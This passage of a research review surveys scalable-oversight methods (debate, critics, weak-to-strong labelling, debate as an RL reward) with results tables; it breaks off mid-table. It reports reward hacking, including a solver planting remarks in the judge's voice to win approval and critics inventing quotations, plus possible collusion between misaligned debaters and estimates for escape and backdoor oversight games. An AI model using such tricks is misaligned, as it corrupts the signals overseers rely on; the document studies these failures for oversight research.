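When models discuss a question and settle it by a vote, the natural baseline is a vote among the same number of independent answers, not any of these baselines. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that discussion does no better than such a vote on reasoning tasks.

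### When the judge cannot see the evidence

The science fiction stories that Khan and colleagues hid from the judge had a median length of about 7,000 tokens. When a debater quoted the story, a program checked the quotation against the text and marked it as verified if it matched.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

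Guessing would score 50%. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between no help and the full text. The human judges were also good at recognizing which of their verdicts were uncertain. Discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Letting people question the debaters made no difference.

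The most encouraging result is that more persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues made some debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This helped the judge because, on these questions, the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants, who have no opponent to refute them, made the judge less accurate.

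The verified quotations were probably essential. Without them, as the researchers acknowledge, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. The debaters' training had also encouraged honesty, so they may have been worse at defending falsehoods than a deceptive model would be.

### When nothing is hidden

Debate may help less when the judge has all the information but is less capable than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine tasks of 128 questions each, with four judges and with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater.

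The earlier result mostly held on the three tasks where a text was hidden from the judge. Debate beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Giving the judge the text worked even better than debate.

On five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the benefit was small or absent:

- Gemma 7B did better without the debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better with it (p = 0.037).
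- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse with the debate.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and so not a weak judge. The relevant evidence therefore comes from the two judges of intermediate strength, and only one of them clearly gained from debate.

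Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues regard assigned consultancy as a weak baseline. A judge who always believed the consultant would score only 50%, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the same judge would score 84% on these text-only tasks, because Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer that often by itself.

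They therefore also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one model chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. Debate no longer led on overall accuracy. Open consultancy was more accurate on the hidden-text tasks, and on the others debate with the strongest judge roughly tied with it at best. Consultancy judges were about equally convinced whether the model had chosen correctly or not, while debate judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Someone choosing between the two methods has to decide whether accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

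Several ways of using more computation did little to help the judge. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and picking the most persuasive of four arguments made no noticeable difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step had no significant effect or made it less accurate. Randomizing the order of the answers worked as well as judging every debate in both orders and took half the computation.

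### A critic for code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues changed the protocol so that no model has to defend an answer it would reject. One copy of the strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and either agrees or disagrees with it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

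The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle solution is correct if it exactly matches the answer grid.

Plain accuracy can be misleading here, because a judge who approves everything looks good whenever most solutions are correct. Elasky and colleagues instead report macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculate

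$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For the verdict "correct", *TP* is the number of correct solutions that the judge approves, *FP* the number of wrong solutions it approves, and *FN* the number of correct solutions it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the $F_1$ scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 75%, but its macro-F1 is only 43%, because its $F_1$ score is 86% (150/175) for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect".

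In the table, "solve rate" is how often each model solves the problems alone, and "false approvals" are wrong solutions that the judge approved, as a share of all problems.

| Task | Debater → judge | Solve rates | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy | False approvals, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
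| Code | Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, so gains in the successful pairings ranged from 7 to 16 points. In these pairings, false approvals fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while wrongful rejections barely changed. If the verdicts are used as rewards, reducing false approvals is more useful than reducing wrongful rejections, because a false approval rewards bad work.

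Rebuttals did not measurably improve the judge's verdicts. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, its macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable from its score after the full debate in all three successful pairings, and 94% to 99% of its verdicts were the same. Elasky and colleagues estimate that stopping after the opening statement cuts the cost per problem from about $0.06 to $0.02 for the larger Qwen pair and from $1.55 to $0.76 for the Opus pair, not counting the original solution.

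On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant gave no significant gain with the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the smaller pair, so the critic's benefit does not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

### Checking a counterexample

One of the programming problems asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*, or a report that no such tree exists. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which comes from a star, a tree in which all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The root's subtree has size *n*, and the other *n* − 1 subtrees each have size 1. But the proposer's program reported that no tree existed only when *s* was less than *n*.

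When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, was given only the solution, it traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found nothing wrong and approved the program, which fails six of its ten hidden tests. In the debate, the critic used the star to argue that the check was too loose. The judge worked out the bound itself and then checked the case *n* = 3, *s* = 3. The program accepts this request because 3 is not less than 3. But the smallest possible sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so no such tree exists, and the judge rejected the program.

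If the judge had only reported that the critic doubted the lower bound, it would have learned nothing about the program. Something similar happened with gpt-oss-20B on another problem. The proposer's program set *m* to 1, doubled it for as long as it was less than *n*, and printed 4*m*. The critic objected that the program fails for *n* = 0, where the right answer is 1. Checking this takes one step, because *m* starts at 1, which is not less than 0, so the loop never runs and the program prints 4. The judge instead wrote a table of checks claiming that the code handled *n* = 0 separately and printed 1, though the code has no such rule. It dismissed the objection and approved the program with 99% confidence.

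Critics also make things up, and they wrongly rejected a correct solution in 3% to 11% of the programming problems, though in under 2% of the puzzles. In one case the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that updates a variable, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. When a critic names a specific input, running the program on it is safer than relying on either model's account.

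### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that separate the successful pairings from the others. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than summarize them.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge, and with its help the judge came within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. In the other two, the critic scored slightly below the unaided judge (gpt-oss) or 0.7 points above it (the smaller Qwen pair). The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this alone is not enough for debate to help the judge.

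Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and record whether the judge had done its own verification. In the successful pairings, the judge did its own verification in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, adding a critic lowered the rate from between 61% and 67% to between 25% and 53%. The critic seems to have made these judges less careful. No person checked Claude Opus's labels, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

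Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The three that worked also involved the most capable models, so general ability could explain the result. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The experiment could also have missed gains of up to about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 points for the smaller Qwen pair.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on the baseline. Elasky and colleagues re-judged the debates of the larger Qwen pair with a stronger judge, a simpler prompt, or both. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test. The table gives macro-F1 in percent.

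| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The debate score hardly changes, but the consultancy score rises when the judge is stronger or is no longer told to be suspicious. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy baseline. A simpler prompt does not always help, though, since it lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format.

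A faulty answer key can also distort the comparison. In an earlier trial on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the judge appeared to approve 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the benchmark. One task, for example, required a series of dates including both the first and last day, but its test accepted only a series with one date fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions and the judge approved their programs, but the programs failed the test. An automated review found faults in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

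In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend testing debate on a small sample with known answers before relying on it for a new kind of task. They suggest comparing the critic's verdicts with those of the judge working alone, then running some short debates and reading them to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims. If the critic is no better than the judge, or the judge only paraphrases the critic, extra rounds are unlikely to help.

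### People and models as judges

Debate may help human judges where it does not help model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that received a consultancy instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

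The debate group started 10 points lower, so the 9-point difference between the final scores is a more cautious estimate of the benefit than the 16-point rise. The final score of 57.6% is also not far above chance. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study did much better, probably because they could settle disputes using verified quotations from a single story.

Carro and colleagues found mixed results for model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the small model Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, debate made it slightly more likely to stick with the wrong answer.

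Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one person's. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve the results further. Voting brought no significant gain for panels of model judges, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not help.

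The weakest judges may need a less adversarial format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the consensus. The protocol beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges.

### As the capability gap grows

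*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed as the supervised model becomes more capable relative to its overseer. The researchers used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 10 games out of 11. They took each model's general ability from a public chatbot ranking and measured its skill as a judge and as a debater separately.

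On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test truthfulness, more capable models were better judges but had no more success as debaters. The second finding is only somewhat reassuring, because a stronger model arguing for the wrong answer also faces a stronger opponent. Engels and colleagues therefore expected debaters' success to stay flat.

From these trends they estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the debaters are 400 points ahead of the judge in general ability. Their estimates for three other oversight games are far lower, at 13.5% for identifying a hidden saboteur among the players, 10.0% for spotting a backdoor in code and 9.4% for stopping a simulated AI from escaping. But a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, debate would therefore improve on guessing by less than 2 percentage points,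 and the estimate moves closer to 50% as the gap widens.

These are extrapolations from straight-line fits, which vary with the questions. On BoolQ's reading questions, even the judges' skill hardly rose with general ability.

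## Training models on the results of debates

One way to train a model on debates is to have a weak model read strong models' arguments before it labels examples, then train a strong student on those labels. Another is to use the judge's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning. The labels in the first approach stay fixed during training, but in the second the judge keeps evaluating the model's new answers, so the model can gradually learn which mistakes the judge misses.

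### Letting a weak model read a debate before labelling

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple version on SciQ. The weak model, Qwen-1.8B-Chat, judged whether a proposed answer to a science question was correct, and two copies of the larger Qwen-7B served as debaters. The team only prompted these models and did not train them for the task.

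1. One debater explains why the answer is correct, and the other explains why it is incorrect.
2. Over two more rounds, each debater revises its explanation after reading its opponent's.
3. The weak model reads both final explanations and answers yes or no.
4. Another copy of Qwen-7B trains on these answers as labels.

The debate made both the weak model and the student slightly less accurate. Having Qwen-7B write relevant background facts for each question, without taking a side, was simpler and worked better.

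| Help for the weak model | Weak model's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| One round of debate | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background facts | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background facts, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |

One question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was "hydrogen". The weak model correctly rejected this answer on its own, but accepted it after reading one debater's point that hydrogen is abundant in living things and the other's that organic compounds contain carbon.

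Sang and colleagues suspect that the debates were too long and intricate for such a small model, and that the debaters followed instructions poorly. They also suggest that debate may not suit questions with objective answers. That explanation is less convincing, because other teams have improved results with debate on programming problems and on SciQ itself.

The table also shows that when labels improve, the student may improve much less. Background facts raised the weak model's accuracy by 7.3 points but the student's by 2.2.

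In a separate experiment without debates, Sang and colleagues trained 17 copies of GPT-2 small on different random samples of the data and combined them into an ensemble, a technique called bagging. The ensemble reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for a single model. With the ensemble's labels, a GPT-2 medium student gained 1.9 points and a GPT-2 large student gained 1.2, but the largest student, GPT-2 XL, did not improve.

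Boosting, which trains each new weak model mainly on examples that the earlier ones got wrong, did not help. With the AdaBoost version, the labels improved by 0.1 points but all three students got slightly worse. By the third round, the newest weak model was barely better than guessing.

### Training weak models on debate transcripts

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li train the weak models to use the arguments. The weak models are copies of Qwen-7B, and Qwen-14B is both debater and student.

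1. Have two copies of Qwen-14B debate whether a proposed answer is correct. The first argues its side, the second argues the opposite and lists flaws in the first argument, and the first replies.
2. Add the transcript to the question, and fine-tune Qwen-7B on half of the data with correct labels.
3. Repeat both steps until there are four weak models, each trained on its own set of debates.
4. Have the four models label the other half of the data, and average their probabilities.
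5. Fine-tune Qwen-14B on the averaged labels.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the performance gap recovered (PGR) in brackets. AnthropicHH contains people's preferences between chatbot responses.

| Dataset | Weak model | Student, plain training | Student, with debates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 (44%) | 92.6 (76%) | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 (51%) | 88.7 (69%) | 89.9 |
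| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 (30%) | 88.8 (57%) | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 (35%) | 50.2 (70%) | 50.8 |

Debates raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. This raised PGR by 18 to 35 points because the weak model's accuracy was at most 3.9 points below the ceiling. The AnthropicHH result is hardly evidence, because guessing would score about 50% and even the model trained on correct labels reached only 50.8%.

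Most of the gain depended on using several weak models and giving each different debates. On three datasets, the student did 0.2 points better than with plain training when a single weak model read the debates. On AnthropicHH, it did no better. Using four weak models that shared the same transcripts added at most another 0.2 points, and giving each of the four its own debates added 0.4 to 0.8 more.

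The benefit may therefore come largely from averaging varied models. Sang and colleagues produced that variety with less compute by varying the training data. Lang, Huang and Li did not test an ensemble of weak models that read no arguments, so their results can't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the arguments.

When one-sided arguments replaced the debates, the student did about as well as with plain training. But each one-sided argument had only one turn, while a debate had three, so the weak models also had less to read. Debates of more than three turns lowered accuracy because Qwen-14B handled long transcripts badly. Using five or six weak models instead of four made little difference.

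The method takes a lot of computation for a gain of about one point. Running four three-turn debates on each of 20,000 examples, the largest number in the study, requires generating 240,000 arguments. It is sensible to try an ensemble without debates first.

### Using the verdict as a reward

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in 2018, but early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Each debater was assigned an answer to defend, and half of the assigned answers were wrong. Such training can produce better advocates, but it does not reward a model for choosing the right answer.

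In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answer. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model supplies the reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge scored 66.7% when it tried to solve the validation problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

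Each training example works as follows:

1. The model, acting as solver, reasons in private and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, acting as critic under a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
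4. The solver's reward *r* is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. A critic that exceeds the word limit pays a penalty.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model on both roles.

Critiques have to be compared on the same solution to determine which is best. For each problem, the algorithm therefore picks one role at random, generates any earlier steps once, and samples several responses for that role. About half of the training goes to solving and half to criticizing.

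After training, only the solver's first answer matters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the study, that the critic is there to make the training signal accurate and that the developer discards the critic's contribution at deployment.

### Measuring whether the judge is being fooled

The DeepMind team compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the other, the reward came from the correct answers, which gave an approximate upper limit on performance. Otherwise, the team used correct answers only to measure progress.

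Kenton and colleagues treat a decline in the judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers as the sign of reward hacking. They measure this ability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{A\cdot R\cdot C\cdot W}}$$

Here *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of answers the judge correctly approves and rejects, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers it wrongly approves and rejects. *A* and *R* are the numbers of answers it approves and rejects overall, and *C* and *W* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

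Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who approves 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.52. If the solver learns to write more persuasively, the judge might approve 69 of the correct answers and 25 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.94 and MCC falls to 0.29, although the solver's answers are no more accurate.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | With further training |
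|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | Accuracy and MCC fell while the reward rose |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held, and MCC stayed stable for much longer |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two peaks. The baseline for this figure is the peak without a critic rather than the judge's own score, so it is not comparable with the PGR figures for weak labels.

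The stability is more useful than the 2.1 points of extra accuracy, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when a run has reached its peak. A developer who stops late loses little accuracy with a critic, but may lose much more without one.

The evidence comes from four debate runs, three runs without a critic, and one run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

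The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, which the team needed to keep two-player training stable. Smaller updates might delay reward hacking on their own. A run without a critic at the same low rate would help show how much of the stability comes from the debate.

### How the solver fools the judge

Without a critic, the solver learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

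In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a pile during the day. A secretary always types the top letter and has finished letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. Any combination of letters 1 to 7 could then be left over, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

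But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it later in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be missing from it. The correct total is therefore

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

The solver then wrote that "Bob can't find flaws" and predicted an "Easy win". Bob was the critic's name, but this run had no critic. The judge repeated the solver's argument and approved the answer.

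A critic can interrupt this. In another problem, the solver had to minimize an expression in three positive numbers. It found a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic, restricted to 100 words, objected that a cubic equation would then have only one real solution, whereas the problem needs three. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the answer.

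Tricks for fooling a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the model did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was far smaller with a judge, and this contrast was even clearer on a smaller dataset. The team attributes this to the judge having the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the model could learn a trick from just a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

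Other ways to help the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, hacking began sooner. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply.

### Adding a rebuttal for a weaker judge

With the standard judge, letting the solver answer the critique brought no advantage. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. The weakened judge's MCC was most stable with a critique and a rebuttal, less stable with a critique alone, and least stable with neither. The solver's accuracy followed the same order.

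The solver trained with the weakened judge and the rebuttal was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a critique. This is the study's best evidence that more debate can compensate for a weaker supervisor.

The arguments were less encouraging. Before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver responded by making accusations and writing in capital letters. The judge still reached better verdicts after this exchange, perhaps because the rebuttal directed its attention back to the mathematics.

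The team also told the solver to give wrong answers that would deceive the judge. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to earn reward. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because an instruction in a prompt is easier to unlearn than a tendency acquired in training.

### How the critic fools the judge

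These results depend on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew longer, and the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The DeepMind team believes that a critic will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict it.

The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for every possible objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this advantage. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whatever the truth, and they don't mind if the critic misleads the judge as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

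But a word limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error in full. Tightening the limit to stop empty rhetoric may also stop useful objections, and the judge will then reward the flawed solutions those objections would have exposed. The team tested limits only up to 150 words, and even then the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated.

Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end critics with either prompt behaved the same way and rarely conceded, because the reward of 1 − *r* gave them nothing for agreeing.

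Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic using correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to classify solutions as right or wrong, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict. It therefore had trouble convincing the judge of many errors it could recognize, perhaps because the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or because those verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

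Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026), in concurrent work, also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but reward hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues, whose own model had more to learn, point out that the model Wells and colleagues used, a version of Qwen3-30B, could already solve and check most of the problems before training. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens.

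A solver can improve even as the judge's verdicts become less reliable. Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment explain that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. If a critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of correct answers and 99% of wrong ones, correct answers still earn ten times as much reward on average, so training still favors them. If the critic wins every time, all answers earn the same reward and the solver has nothing to learn from.

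### Whether the critic needs training

Training a critic makes reinforcement learning slower and harder to keep stable, so a trained critic needs to outperform a prompted one to be worthwhile. Gould and colleagues tested this using best-of-*n* sampling as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The judge scored each exchange by the probability it gave to the solution being correct.

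They simulated a better-trained solver by sampling *n* solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. A better-trained critic instead keeps the critique that lowers the solution's score most. With *N* solutions ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), the chance of selecting the solution with rank *k* is

$$P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, raising *n* from 1 to 10 increases the chance of selecting the top one from 2% to 18%. The team changed *n* separately for the solver and the critic, so it could see which was responsible for an improvement. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean.

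Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone eventually lowered accuracy on programming and proofs. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reduced this problem. Selecting the strongest critiques barely changed overall accuracy any further on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving the solver more tokens to think worked better than debate.

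These results don't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic, because the estimates become noisier as the selection gets stricter. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique added very little except on programming with a rebuttal. Someone with a fixed budget may therefore do better to sample several critiques and average the scores.

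A stronger critic helped on some programming questions, usually because it could calculate a counterexample. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. For a root with two leaves, the formula gives 6. A weak critic also got 6 and found no error. A stronger critic got 4, and the judge rejected the program with near certainty. The correct value is 5, because reaching the first leaf takes one step and reaching the other takes four more on average. The judge was therefore right to reject the program, although the stronger critic's value was also wrong.

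Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary experiments, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, which suggested to them that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-*n* sampling only chooses among a fixed set of answers to one question, while a solver trained with reinforcement learning can learn a trick that works against the same critic on every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such tricks. The method can therefore reject a bad protocol with little compute before training, but a protocol that passes could still fail under reinforcement learning.

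The theory does not settle such practical questions either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test the prover-estimator protocol on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

### Tasks without a correct answer

The DeepMind team could measure reward hacking in mathematics, but developers mainly need judges for tasks where no program can check the result, such as open-ended research or writing maintainable code. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones in those tasks. Mathematics has its own difficulty, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is flawed. Spotting a mistake was therefore not always enough, and the judge sometimes had to work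 out the answer itself.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing such tasks with a smaller model and judge, and using a more capable judge that is not used in training in place of correct answers. They also warn that debate only works if both sides try to win. Already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so the method has to start with a model that does not yet do this.

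## Training a grader on easy problems and using it on hard ones

In a debate, the weak judge still has to reach a verdict on the hard problem, whereas in easy-to-hard generalization a grader trained on easy problems does this. The human supervisor never reads the solutions to hard problems, so a persuasive one can't mislead them, but the grader may misjudge it without anybody noticing.

### Splitting the problems by difficulty

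Sun and colleagues trained a solution writer and a grader on levels 1 to 3 of MATH. For levels 4 and 5 they kept only the questions. They then used the grader's scores to choose among the writer's solutions, or as rewards in reinforcement learning, and measured accuracy on 500 test problems from all five levels.

Both models were versions of Llemma, a language model specialized in mathematics, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The writer learned from worked solutions that other models had produced as a stand-in for human work. One dataset, PRM800K, contains solutions by GPT-4 in which people marked each step as right or wrong. The other, MetaMath, contains solutions by ChatGPT, and an automatic method called Math-Shepherd labeled the steps.

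### Scoring whole solutions or single steps

Labels for an outcome reward model are easy to produce because a program can compare each final answer with the answer key, but a process reward model normally needs people to mark every step.

To score a whole solution, Sun and colleagues used either the product of its step scores or the lowest one. If a solution has five steps and each scores 0.9, the product is 0.59. If one of the five scores 0.1 instead, the product falls to 0.07, so one low-scoring step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The product also penalizes length, because ten steps at 0.9 give only 0.35.

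Sun and colleagues also trained a combined model on both kinds of label. The table shows each 7B grader's accuracy, in percent, on test sets where guessing would score 50%.

| Grader | Single steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3 | 71.7 |
| Process | 80.4 | 63.5 |
| Combined | 79.8 | 74.4 |

The combined model judged steps nearly as well as the process model and was the best at judging whole solutions. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also supports mixing the two signals in reinforcement learning, but its evidence comes from single runs of a very small model and 45 test problems.

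Outcome labels can mark a solution as correct even when its reasoning is unsound. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) took 195 geometry problems that a 7B model had answered correctly at least once, and had GPT-5.4 check one solution with the correct answer for each problem, without seeing the answer key. It judged that the stated premises supported only 12 of the 195 derivations. People reviewed 20 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them. An outcome grader trained on solutions like these would learn to reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

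### Choosing among sampled answers

The simplest use of a grader is best-of-*n*, which keeps the solution with the highest score. Weighted voting instead adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} r_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of solution *i* and $r_i$ is its score. Plain majority voting is the special case in which every score is 1. Suppose a model writes six solutions that give three different answers:

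| Answer | Scores | Votes | Total score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
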